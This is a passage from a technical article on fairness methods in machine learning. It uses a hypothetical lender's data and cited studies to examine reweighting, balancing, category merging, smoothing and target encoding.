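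Survey weights correct for a sample that doesn't mirror the population. In the simplest version, the weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If Z made up 10% of the relevant population instead of 4%, its members would each get a weight of 2.5. Even for this purpose the weights can fail. Pew Research Center cites two studies of online opt-in surveys in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only minimally and sometimes increased it. (The Adult dataset includes a column of survey weights, "fnlwgt", which Kamiran and Calders left out of their experiments. It has nothing to do with fairness weights.)

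The table shows what each technique does to Z's 8 approvals and 32 refusals.

| Technique | Approvals and refusals in Z afterwards | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 22 and 18, by weight | Group and label are associated |
| Relabelling | 22 and 18, after 14 changed labels | The same, if borderline labels are the wrong ones |
| Uniform sampling | 22 and 18, by random draws | The same, for algorithms that don't accept weights |
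| Preferential sampling | 22 and 18, by copying and dropping borderline records | The same, if discrimination affects mostly borderline cases |
| Equal group sizes | 50 and 200, by weight | Small groups have little influence |
| Survey weights | 20 and 80, by weight | The sample doesn't match the population |

Researchers have since proposed weights that differ between individuals. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) describes a method that gives every group the same total weight but weights people within each group by how likely the model is to misclassify them. Another method bases the weights on how well a record agrees with an estimate of the unobserved true label. *IFFair* (2025) uses estimates of how much each record contributes to unfairness, and limits the loss of predictive performance to what the user will accept. Unlike Kamiran and Calders' formula, which needs only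 a table of counts, these methods need a model to compute the weights.

### Why should base rates be equal?

The formula makes every group's base rate equal to the overall base rate, so anyone who uses it needs a reason to want equal base rates. Kamiran and Calders describe three situations that give different reasons.

- An employment bureau's records show that companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts. The labels are the product of discrimination.
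- Interviewers in different hospitals answer vague questions, such as whether a patient is anxious, by different standards. The labels are inconsistent, and the researchers think differences between interviewers are a likelier explanation than differences between patients.
- A bank can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, so it uses ethnicity as a stand-in. The labels are correct and the pattern is real on average, but judging individuals by it is still discrimination.

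In the mortgage case, the argument is that the bank should not act on the difference even though it exists, so the premise isn't always that past labels were unfair. They make the same point about car insurance, where men have more accidents but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less.

They also concede that complete equality is often too strict. An insurer can reasonably take a driver's past crashes into account, even if it then turns away more men than women. The plain formula can't allow for this because it uses only group and label.

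### When the label is a biased decision

Reweighting was designed for labels like the lender's approvals. Suppose an audit found that 110 of X's 200 applicants met the lender's own criteria but loan officers had wrongly refused 30 of them. The correct base rate for X would then be 55%, and the weights would produce the right totals.

But the weights would not correct the 30 mistakes. They raise the weighted number of approvals to 110 by counting each of the 80 approved applicants as 1.375 people, while the 30 applicants who were wrongly refused stay in the data as refusals, each with a weight of 0.75. If the loan officers mostly turned down people with irregular earnings, a model can still learn that pattern from the records. Where a lender can find out which decisions were wrong, correcting those labels is better than reweighting.

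Evidence of bias also doesn't establish that 55% is the right base rate. If the officers had wrongly refused 10 people in X rather than 30, X's correct base rate would be 45%. Reweighting also lowers Y's base rate from 70% to 55%, even though unfair refusals in X are no reason to think that too many people in Y got loans.

*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) proves a guarantee about how well reweighting repairs data in which some of a group's favourable records are missing. A model's reweighted loss (its average penalty for errors) on the damaged data is between α²/4 and 4/α times its loss on the undamaged data, where α depends on how evenly the records are spread over groups and labels. This guarantee is loose, since even if α is 1, it allows the reweighted loss to be anywhere from a quarter of the true loss to four times it.

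### When the label is a measured outcome

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting in a simulation where the premise is false. All the patients' recorded diagnoses were accurate, and the illness really was more common in one group than in the other. In one scenario, a group with 20% of the patients had a prevalence of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. The benefit at stake for sick patients was being identified by the model.

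Prevalence was 10.7% overall and 13.5% in the smaller group, so by the formula each sick patient in that group gets a weight of about 10.7 / 13.5 = 0.79. The group's real cases therefore count about a fifth less in training. Over 3,000 simulated datasets, the share of the group's cases that a logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8% with reweighting, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 group members.

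Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the gap between the groups in the share of cases missed shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. These figures don't show that about three quarters of the reduction came from missing more sick people in the smaller group. When the higher-prevalence group was the majority, its share of cases missed rose by only 2 points, because the overall prevalence was already close to that group's.

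These are simulated patients with one protected attribute, which the model could see, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a hospital, but the objection to the premise still applies there. A higher rate of illness may well have unjust causes, but a model that underestimates that rate will not help the people who are ill.

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that the effect of reweighting depends on how the labels were produced. If the condition is more common in a minority group and doctors record it accurately, reweighting leads to more missed cases, as in the simulation. But if women in that group are less likely to be screened or treated, many of their cases go unrecorded and the group's recorded prevalence is too low. Reweighting then raises the group's predicted risk and may partly correct the error. To tell which situation applies, an analyst needs outside evidence,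 such as screening rates or a study that examined everyone.

A lender faces the same question if it changes the label from approval to repayment. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, point out that if the ability to repay differs between groups, equal acceptance rates will lead to more defaults in one of them. Borrowers who default end up in debt and find it harder to get credit later. The lender could therefore have good reason to reweight its approval records but leave its repayment records unchanged.

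## When reweighting changes the trained model

Kamiran and Calders' weights make group and label independent in the lender's training data. The classifier can still approve very different shares of W and X, because the features carry information about the group. Suppose steady jobs are more common in W, even among people with the same label. The table leaves out Y and Z but keeps the weights from the lender's full data.

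| | W | X | Approval rate, unweighted | Approval rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 336 approved, 140 refused | 40 approved, 24 refused | 70% | 67% |
| No steady job | 84 approved, 140 refused | 40 approved, 96 refused | 34% | 37% |

A classifier that uses only job status and predicts the more common outcome will approve everyone with a steady job and no one else, with or without the weights. The weights move the approval rate for each job status by only about 2 points, and neither rate crosses 50%. The classifier approves 68% of W and 32% of X, a gap of 36 points, compared with 20 points in the labels.

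The other problem is that new applicants have no weights. If a classifier reproduced every label, a test on the weighted records would show no gap between W and X, since approvals make up 55% of each group's weight. But the classifier would still approve 60% of the actual people in W and 40% of those in X.

### Why a simple model responds to weights

Training minimises the weighted total of the losses on all records, so weights matter when a better fit on one record means a worse fit on another. Suppose all 40 people in Z have identical features, which nobody else shares. The model must give them all the same probability of approval, and with the usual classification loss the best value is the weighted share of approvals. Without weights this is 8 out of 40, or 20%, so the classifier refuses everyone in Z. With weights it is 22 out of 40, or 55%, so the classifier approves them all.

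If the data also includes a column that distinguishes the 40 people, such as income to the nearest dollar, a flexible enough model can give the eight approved applicants a probability near 1 and the other 32 a probability near 0. The loss on each record is then close to zero, and multiplying it by a weight of 2.75 barely changes it.

Data are "separable" for a model if some setting of its parameters classifies every record correctly. Many real datasets are separable for large neural networks. A decision tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one outcome also fits every record. Weights may change which splits the tree chooses, but they can't change the prediction within a leaf, because all the records there have the same outcome.

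### What happens during long training

Many different models can fit the same records perfectly. In gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, the weights on the records mostly affect how fast training reaches one of these models, rather than which one it reaches.

Suppose a linear model starts at zero and minimises squared error on two records, each with a feature that the other lacks. One record has a weight of 2.75 and the other 0.5625. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 27.5% of the remaining error on the first record and 5.6% on the second. After 10 steps, 4% of the original error is left on the first record and 56% on the second. After 200 steps, less than 0.001% is left on either.

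Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a general version of this result. ("ERM", empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) It covers linear models with more parameters than records, as long as no record's features are a combination of the others'. The argument goes like this:

1. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of every record's features to the parameters. The weights affect only the multiples.
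2. The parameters can therefore only reach values that are the starting point plus a combination of the records' features.
3. Exactly one of these values fits every record.
4. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must end up there, whatever the weights were.

They demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits and a model with 784 parameters. Unweighted training, weighted training and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. They also extended the proof to very wide neural networks.

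Classification is a little different because the usual loss never quite reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. For a record that the model classifies correctly by a margin m, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by 2.75 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 2.75, or about 1, which matters a lot when margins are around 2 but very little when they are around 50. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For linear classifiers, the boundary between approval and refusal eventually settles as far as possible from the nearest records on either side, and its position doesn't depend on the weights.

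Byrd and Lipton's experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) prompted much of this theory. They trained networks to distinguish photos of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network classified as dogs. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it uses majority votes over nine runs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication, also found that the weights' effect fades.

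Byrd and Lipton weighted records by label alone, but Zhai and colleagues' proof covers any fixed positive weights, including those of Kamiran and Calders.

Weights can still be useful in neural networks, because their effect can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to level off. Someone who stops at the usual point will still see an effect, but its size will depend on when they stop.

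### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the example weights' influence. This makes sense because the penalty stops the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the weights' influence.

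They weren't satisfied with the L2 penalty as a solution. A weight of 2.75 is supposed to make a record count 2.75 times, but with the penalty, the weight's effect depends on the penalty's size, and they knew of no principled way to choose that size.

Zhai and colleagues proved that a regularisation penalty makes a real difference only if it is large enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data. In their six-image experiment, the three methods still converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10. They acknowledge that their theory assumes very long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size in a particular network.

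The lender can check whether reweighting is likely to matter by measuring the model's accuracy on the training data. A logistic regression with a dozen features will make many mistakes on 1,000 applicants, so reweighting can change the trained model. If a large model gets nearly every training record right, reweighting is probably having little effect.

### How large models memorise small groups

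Weighting can also fail small groups in particular. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. The researchers weighted the photos so that each of the four combinations of hair colour and sex counted equally, which also makes hair colour independent of sex in the weighted data. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test photos in its worst combination. Large networks fitted the training photos perfectly but misclassified more than 60% of test photos in their worst combination.

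Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require little memorisation. About 98% of the men in CelebA aren't blond, so a network can predict hair colour from sex and memorise the 1,387 exceptions. Weighting these exceptions more heavily doesn't prevent this, since the network already classifies them correctly in training. But memorising one blond man's photo doesn't help it recognise another. In the lender's case, a large network could learn to refuse anyone who resembles the people in Z and memorise the eight people in Z who were approved.

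Discarding records worked much better than weighting them. When the researchers cut every combination to the size of the smallest, a large network's worst error rate fell to 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted network's 11.3%, though it was trained on only 3.4% of the photos. Exceptions to the shortcut are not rare in balanced data, so memorising them is no longer the easiest way to fit the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar benefit for maximum-margin classifiers on data where extreme values are common.

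The lender can't easily copy this because it has too few records. In CelebA, 3.4% of the photos is still about 5,500 photos. The lender's smallest combination of group and label is the eight approved applicants in Z, so cutting all eight combinations to that size would leave 64 of the 1,000 records.

### Simple balancing and more complex methods

Studies of this problem usually report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across all combinations of group and label. This accuracy limits how large the equalized odds difference can be. If worst-group accuracy is 88%, every group has a true positive rate between 88% and 100% and a false positive rate between 0% and 12%, so the equalized odds difference can't exceed 12 percentage points.

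*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared simple balancing with more complex methods on four datasets: CelebA, Waterbirds (photos of birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds), CivilComments (toxic and harmless online comments) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

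| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 |
| Discarding records | 85.6 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO and reweighting both average 81.3%, while discarding records averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues recommend discarding records as the first method to try, because it is faster and holds up better in long training runs.

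For the models in the table, the researchers chose the settings and stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. So even a team that doesn't use group membership in training needs it to choose a model.

The gain from reweighting also depends on how good the baseline is. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 83.3% and lowered average accuracy by 2 points. Idrissi and colleagues later got a similar result with reweighting, but their standard training already reached 79.7%, probably because they tuned more of its settings. On MultiNLI, reweighting in the 2019 study did slightly worse than standard training on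 both average and worst-group accuracy. The network seemed to give too much weight to the rarest combination and too little to the others.

### Reweighting in credit scoring

Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight fairness methods on seven credit datasets, which are more relevant to the lender than photos of birds. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 307,511 borrowers. The label was repayment, and the groups were people under and over 25. The researchers applied reweighting by resampling the data, then trained four types of model on the resampled data. The table shows the average change for five of the methods, relative to a model with no fairness intervention.

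| Method | How it works | Profit | Demographic parity difference | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Balances group and label in the data | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Shifts feature values so that groups have similar distributions | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that reveal the group | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Reject option classification | Changes borderline decisions to favour the disadvantaged group | −31% | −75% | −75% |
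| Equalized odds processor | Adjusts finished predictions to equalise error rates | −60% | −26% | +11% |

Reweighting was the second most effective method for narrowing both gaps, and it reduced profit less than the most effective one. It also reduced the AUC by 3% and widened the gap in precision by 38%.

The researchers calculated profit by assuming that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of its value, that 55% of defaults cost nothing and that 10% cost the whole loan, with losses on the rest spread evenly in between. The average default therefore costs 27.5% of the loan, roughly what a repaid loan earns. A bank with thinner margins or heavier losses would get different results.

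A worthwhile improvement in fairness can also cost much less than the average loss of 23%. Kozodoi and colleagues looked at the best result available for each level of fairness and found that a lender could bring the gap in error rates below 20 points for about 5% of its profit. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35%.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found a loss of predictive performance in their more recent benchmark. In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) combined reweighting with methods from later stages, using German Credit and simulated borrowers. On the simulated data, reweighting alone had an accuracy of about 0.61. Adding the prejudice remover raised it to 0.74, but adding reject option classification lowered it to 0.49, even though reject option classification reached 0.82 by itself.

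Their fairness results are harder to interpret because opposite gaps can cancel out in their metric. They add the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates and take half the absolute value of the sum. If a classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, the first gap is +1 and the second is −1, so the formula as printed gives a perfect score of zero. (Kozodoi and colleagues reverse the sign of the second gap, so their formula gives this classifier the worst possible score.) If the code follows the printed formula, the near-zero gaps the paper reports for most methods on simulated data are weak evidence of fairness.

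German Credit is also an unreliable basis for ranking methods. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) repeated ten-fold cross-validation on it with 10,000 different divisions of the data and found that equal opportunity varied more than accuracy. Only about 190 of the 1,000 borrowers belong to the younger group, so each fold contains about 19 of them. If 13 of these repaid, changing the prediction for one of those 13 moves the group's true positive rate by almost 8 percentage points.

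### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN v2.5 has no obvious way to apply record weights. A lender gives the pretrained network the 1,000 labelled records as context, along with a new applicant's features, and the network makes a prediction without changing its parameters. This process doesn't minimise a loss over the lender's records, so there is no loss term to multiply by the weight of 2.75.

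The lender can still choose which records to supply. With uniform sampling, for example, the context would contain 22 approved and 18 refused applicants from Z instead of the original 8 and 32. These networks use the records through attention, which averages over rows and gives more influence to the relevant ones. Two identical rows together get twice the attention of one, so copying a record should act roughly like doubling its weight.

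The proofs about long training don't apply here, because the network never trains on the lender's records. But choosing rows has the same limitation as weighting them. If steady jobs are more common in W, a balanced context still contains that pattern, and the network can still use it. The lender would have to compare predictions for real, unweighted applicants to find out how much the choice of rows helped.

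### Is the loss of accuracy real?

Most of these comparisons report a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Some researchers argue that the trade-off appears partly because the models are tested on biased labels.

In the audit described earlier, loan officers had wrongly refused 30 of the 200 people in X, so 110 should have got loans instead of 80. Suppose one classifier reproduces the officers' decisions and another approves all 110. The first is 100% accurate in X against the recorded labels and the second 85%, but these figures swap when accuracy is measured against the correct labels. The second classifier's approval rate in X is 5 points below W's rate of 60%, while the first's is 20 points below. An analyst who has only the recorded labels will conclude that making the model fairer lowers its accuracy in X by 15 points.

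Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, generalise this argument. They define a fair world as one in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. All groups then have the same base rate, so the common fairness measures no longer conflict. In 25 simulations, they generated data for a biased world and a fair one, trained models on the biased data and gradually strengthened a demographic parity constraint. As the constraint got stronger, the models' AUC fell on biased test data but rose on test data from the fair world.

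Nobody has data from the fair world outside a simulation, so the researchers approximate it. One method, warping, gives each member of the disadvantaged group the value at the same rank in the other group's distribution. For example, a Black applicant whose debt ratio is at the 30th percentile among Black applicants gets the debt ratio at the 30th percentile among white applicants. They tested warping on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 68% of white and 49% of Black applicants. Using warped data instead of the original reduced the demographic parity difference from 19 points to under 1 point, while the AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.713.

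Each model was tested on its own version of the data, so the second AUC measures how well a model predicts warped outcomes rather than real applicants' outcomes.

More fundamentally, nobody can observe the fair world to check the approximation. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their methods need a correct diagram of what causes what. Instead, they check whether a stronger fairness constraint improves performance on the processed test data. But processing that only made approval independent of race would probably pass this check too, even if the result looked nothing like a fair world. They also treat every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, which they call a simplification.

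The argument is strongest for labels that record human decisions. An audit can estimate how many of those decisions were wrong, and the lender can then measure accuracy on a corrected sample without having to imagine a fair world.

It is weaker for repayment. Differences in repayment may well result from past injustice, and in the fair world they would disappear. But the bank's borrowers live in the actual world, and the bank loses money when they default. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated profit losses from repayment records, so correcting biased approval decisions would not eliminate those losses.

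## Merging sparse categories in the data a model learns from

Merging small groups into "Other" changes what a record contains, unlike reweighting, which changes only how much the record counts. Analysts also merge rare values in columns such as occupation or country of birth. This can affect fairness too, for example if members of one group hold many of the rare jobs.

The most common reason for merging is that a rate based on a handful of records is unreliable. Another is that many algorithms require numerical input, and the usual conversion gives each category its own column, so a list of 500 occupations becomes 500 columns filled almost entirely with zeros. Merging also protects privacy, because the only applicant from a particular country is easy to identify. For this reason, public records from the American Community Survey, the census survey that Folktables draws on, identify no area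 with fewer than 100,000 people.

In *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes*, a study based on that survey, Ko, Ziani and colleagues (2024) merged categories because the separate samples were extremely small. They combined Asian subgroups such as Chinese, Japanese and Pacific Islander into "Asian", and people of two races with people of three or more. They also combined grades 9, 10 and 11 into one level of schooling.

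The study is about small groups. In a simulated 1% sample of Nebraska, estimates of average income had larger errors for Native American, Black and Asian residents than for white residents. Because of the merge, these results can't show whether the errors were even larger for Pacific Islanders. Merging school grades is easier to defend, since people who left school after grade 9 probably resemble those who left after grade 10.

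Categories are sometimes merged before researchers see the data. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that warns colleges about struggling students, used 168,550 student records. These records already grouped non-binary students, students who had chosen "Other" or "Prefer not to say" and students with no recorded gender into a single "Unknown Gender" category of 154 people. A model trained on this gender column can't distinguish a non-binary student from one whose gender wasn't recorded.

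### A trade of variance for bias

Suppose the lender's records are a sample from a longer run of similar applicants. Z's approval rate of 20% comes from 40 people, so its standard error, the typical distance between a sample rate and the long-run rate, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points. Merging Y and Z gives both a rate of 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The merged rate is more stable, but if the long-run rates are close to the recorded ones, it is about 20 points too low for Y and 30 points too high for Z, and collecting more records wouldn't correct these errors.

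Smoothing is a less drastic alternative. It moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves small groups further:

smoothed rate = n/(n + m) × group's own rate + m/(n + m) × overall rate,

where n is the group's size and m sets the strength. With m = 40, Y keeps 60% of its own rate and Z keeps half.

| Group | Own rate (standard error in points) | After merging Y and Z | After smoothing, m = 40 |
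|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% (1.9) | 60% | 59.7% |
| X | 40% (3.5) | 40% | 42.5% |
| Y | 70% (5.9) | 50% | 64% |
| Z | 20% (6.3) | 50% | 37.5% |

Analysts usually compare such estimates by their mean squared error, which is the squared standard error plus the squared bias. If Z's long-run rate is 20%, merging raises the mean squared error for Z from 40 to more than 900. Merging would lower the error only if Y's long-run rate were within about 8 percentage points of Z's. With a tenth as many people in each group, the limit would be about 23 points. So the case for merging gets stronger as groups get smaller, but it also gets harder to tell from the data whether the groups are alike.

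Choosing m involves a similar assumption. A value of 40 suits groups whose long-run rates typically differ from the overall rate by about 8 points. The lender's groups seem to differ by much more, which suggests an m of around 5, though four groups are very few to base this on. With that value, Y's smoothed rate would be 69% and Z's 24%. Other fairness research uses the same weight. *MESD* (2026), for example, uses it to steady estimates for small subgroups when comparing how stable a model's explanations are.

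### One-hot and target encoding

Whether merging is needed also depends on how the analyst turns categories into numbers. One-hot encoding creates a column for each category, so W becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and X becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Target encoding replaces each category with its average label, so W becomes 0.60 and Z becomes 0.20. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) calls methods like target encoding "supervised" because they use the label, and calls one-hot encoding "unsupervised".

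Target encoding needs only one column however many categories there are, which removes one reason for merging. But if a sparse category contains only one person, its average label is that person's label, so the encoded column reveals the label during training. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a remedy called leave-one-out encoding, which excludes the current row from the average. Smoothing also helps. With m = 40, a category containing one approved applicant would get a value of 0.56 instead of 1.

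Target encoding can also merge groups without anyone deciding to, because two groups with the same approval rate get the same number. The model then can't learn that, say, savings matter more in one group than in the other.

The choice of encoding may make little difference to overall performance. In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study that predicts diabetes and prediabetes from US health survey data, the results barely changed between one-hot encoding, target encoding and arbitrary integer codes. However, a large change in a category with few people can easily have little effect on overall performance.

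### Two kinds of unfairness from encoding

*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of bias that come from encoding a protected attribute.

Irreducible bias comes from real differences in the labels between groups. Suppose the group is the only feature, and the classifier approves everyone in groups with an approval rate above 50% and nobody in the others. If W's rate is above 50% and X's is below, the true positive rate is 100% in W and 0% in X. The equal opportunity difference is then as large as it can be, and more data wouldn't reduce it.

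Reducible bias comes from small samples. A group with a long-run approval rate of 60% might have only five people in the records. There is a 32% chance that the lender approved two or fewer of them, in which case the classifier refuses everyone in the group. With 500 people, this would almost never happen. Sampling error can also narrow a gap between groups by chance, so a small group's measured fairness may move in either direction.

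Merging Y and Z makes the classifier treat the two groups alike. Their combined approval rate is exactly 50%, so the classifier refuses all 100 people, including the 42 in Y whom the lender approved. If the lender had approved one more person from either group, the classifier would approve all 100.

Smoothing protects small groups against small-sample errors by pulling their rates toward the overall rate, which doesn't always benefit them. Suppose the classifier uses the smoothed rate as its score, again with m = 40 and a threshold of 50%. If the overall rate is 55%, a group of five with one approval scores 51%, so the classifier approves everyone in it. If the overall rate is 45%, a group of five with three approvals scores only 47%, so the classifier refuses everyone in it.

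### The COMPAS experiments

Mougan and colleagues tested these ideas on COMPAS data with logistic regression, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. The models predicted the COMPAS tool's own risk rating, with "medium" and "high" merged into one class, rather than whether a person was arrested again. The positive class is therefore the unfavourable outcome, and the true positive rate is the share of people rated medium or high whom the model also put in that class.

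Including ethnicity raised the AUC by at least 0.04 in every experiment, but it also widened the gaps between groups, in some cases tenfold. Target encoding without smoothing behaved much like one-hot encoding. The researchers then weakened the encoded values, either by smoothing them or by adding random noise to them in the training data. With the strongest noise, the results often matched those of a model without ethnicity. Both techniques therefore allow a range of settings between using the column fully and dropping it. Merging all of a column's categories also amounts to dropping it, because the column then contains no information.

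Between the extremes, a moderate amount of noise (a standard deviation of about 0.3) removed most of the unfairness in the logistic regression and lowered the overall AUC only slightly. But the AUC fell sharply among Asian and Native American defendants, who each make up less than 1% of the data, and only a little among African-American defendants, who make up 44%. An analyst who looked only at the overall AUC would have missed the sharp drops in the two small groups.

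Smoothing worked for logistic regression and the neural network but had almost no effect on the tree model. The researchers attribute this to decision trees using the order of the values rather than the distances between them. In the lender's case, smoothing raises Z from 20% to 37.5% and X from 40% to 42.5%. Z is still below X, so a tree can split between them as easily as before.

They also combined ethnicity and marital status into one column with 46 values, such as "African-American Single". Among models trained without the protected attribute, the largest equal opportunity gap was 0.015 between ethnic groups, 0.08 between marital statuses and 0.16 between the combined groups. They take this as evidence that combining attributes worsens discrimination.

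That conclusion goes too far, because the combined column wasn't an input to these models. An ethnic group's true positive rate is an average over its married, single and other members, so splitting the groups by marital status can't shrink the largest gap between any two of them. Some of the 46 groups are also tiny, which adds differences due to chance. The figures are better evidence that broad categories can hide large gaps. When the researchers included the combined column, both encodings widened the gap further, but regularised target encoding narrowed it again while still improving predictions.

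The findings were similar for census income data from California, though including race improved the AUC less. The study used default model settings and only two datasets, so the best noise level is unlikely to apply to other data.

### How much detail to train on

The fairest model for small groups doesn't always come from the most detailed labels. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, trained models on Californian records from 2018, using the Folktables tasks on income and commuting time. They labelled Asian and Pacific Islander residents at three levels of detail:

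- one group for everyone
- two groups, "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander"
- more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian

The researchers compared an ordinary neural network with five fairness methods. One adjusts record weights during training, and another trains a series of classifiers with different costs for different errors. A third adds a penalty for unequal true positive rates, a fourth mixes several logistic regressions, and the fifth trains a learner against an auditor that searches for unfairly treated groups. The researchers evaluated every model on the most detailed labels, whatever labels it had trained on, using the largest gap in true positive rates between any two subgroups.

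Training on the most detailed labels often failed to produce the smallest gap between the detailed subgroups. On commuting time, the learner–auditor method with two groups had the smallest gap, at 0.03 ± 0.01. The researchers suggest that models may overfit when groups are small, and that some groups may be similar enough to benefit from sharing data. The best level of detail varied between methods and tasks, and they found no way to predict it. They expect detailed labels to be more useful in post-processing, where a method typically fits only one or two numbers per group, such as a threshold.

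The experiment provides limited evidence about very sparse categories, because the researchers first removed every subgroup with fewer than 300 people, or with fewer than 30 people for either label. A group like Z, with 40 people and eight approvals, would have been excluded, though overfitting is presumably a bigger danger for such a group.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing several levels of detail in training but evaluating at the finest level available, with error bars for small groups. An analyst who merges Y and Z for training can still report fairness results for each by keeping the original column for evaluation.

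### What to do with "Other"

A second study compared three ways of handling people whose recorded race is "Other": treating them as their own group, reassigning each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out of training. Each approach was judged by its accuracy for these people.

Keeping the group separate was often best for predicting employment, but no approach was best throughout for predicting income, where reassigning the group did better than keeping it separate with two of the fairness methods. Leaving the group out made two other methods unusable, because they can't make predictions for a group absent from training.

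Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 census in which 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic. People in an "Other" category that a lender creates by merging Y and Z don't have that much in common, so good results for the census category don't justify the lender's merge. Wang and colleagues also warn against letting an algorithm reassign people without human oversight, since it might put a non-binary person in a gender category they don't belong to.

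### Borrowing from similar groups

Merging is a crude way to let a model learn about a small group from other people's records. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that can help decide when this is reasonable. They trained a neural network on one group at a time, using the same number of records for each, and tested it on Black women. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
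|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health insurance | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Commuting time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

The choice of training records hardly affected how well the model predicted income. For health insurance, training on a mixture of records from white women and Black men worked nearly as well as training on records from Black women. For commuting time, even the best mixture fell short, so a model needs records from Black women. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but the lender could run the same check by training on Y and testing on Z.

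The AUC ignores base rates, so Y and Z could pass this test and still have approval rates of 70% and 20%. The lender could then train one model with an indicator for each group, which shares everything except the group's overall level. Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, simulated a case where this isn't enough, with 300 people in one group and 100 in the other. Three of the ten useful features had three times as much effect in the small group. A model with a group indicator predicted poorly for the small group because it used the same effects for both groups, while a separate model for the small group had too little data. The best model shared effects but let each group deviate from them, with a separate penalty on each group's effects. When the effects were the same in both groups, the simpler methods did about as well.

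In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) try to let the data determine how much to borrow from other states when estimating a group's school test results in one state. The US national assessment doesn't publish a group's average for a state if the group's sample has fewer than 62 students. In some years this rule has hidden the results of American Indian and Alaska Native students in more than 40 states. The standard method for small samples gives each feature the same effect in every state and adjusts only each state's overall level. Their method estimates how much each feature's effect varies between states, and borrows less where it varies more. They tested both methods on simulated students, with scores on a scale whose standard deviation is 40 points.

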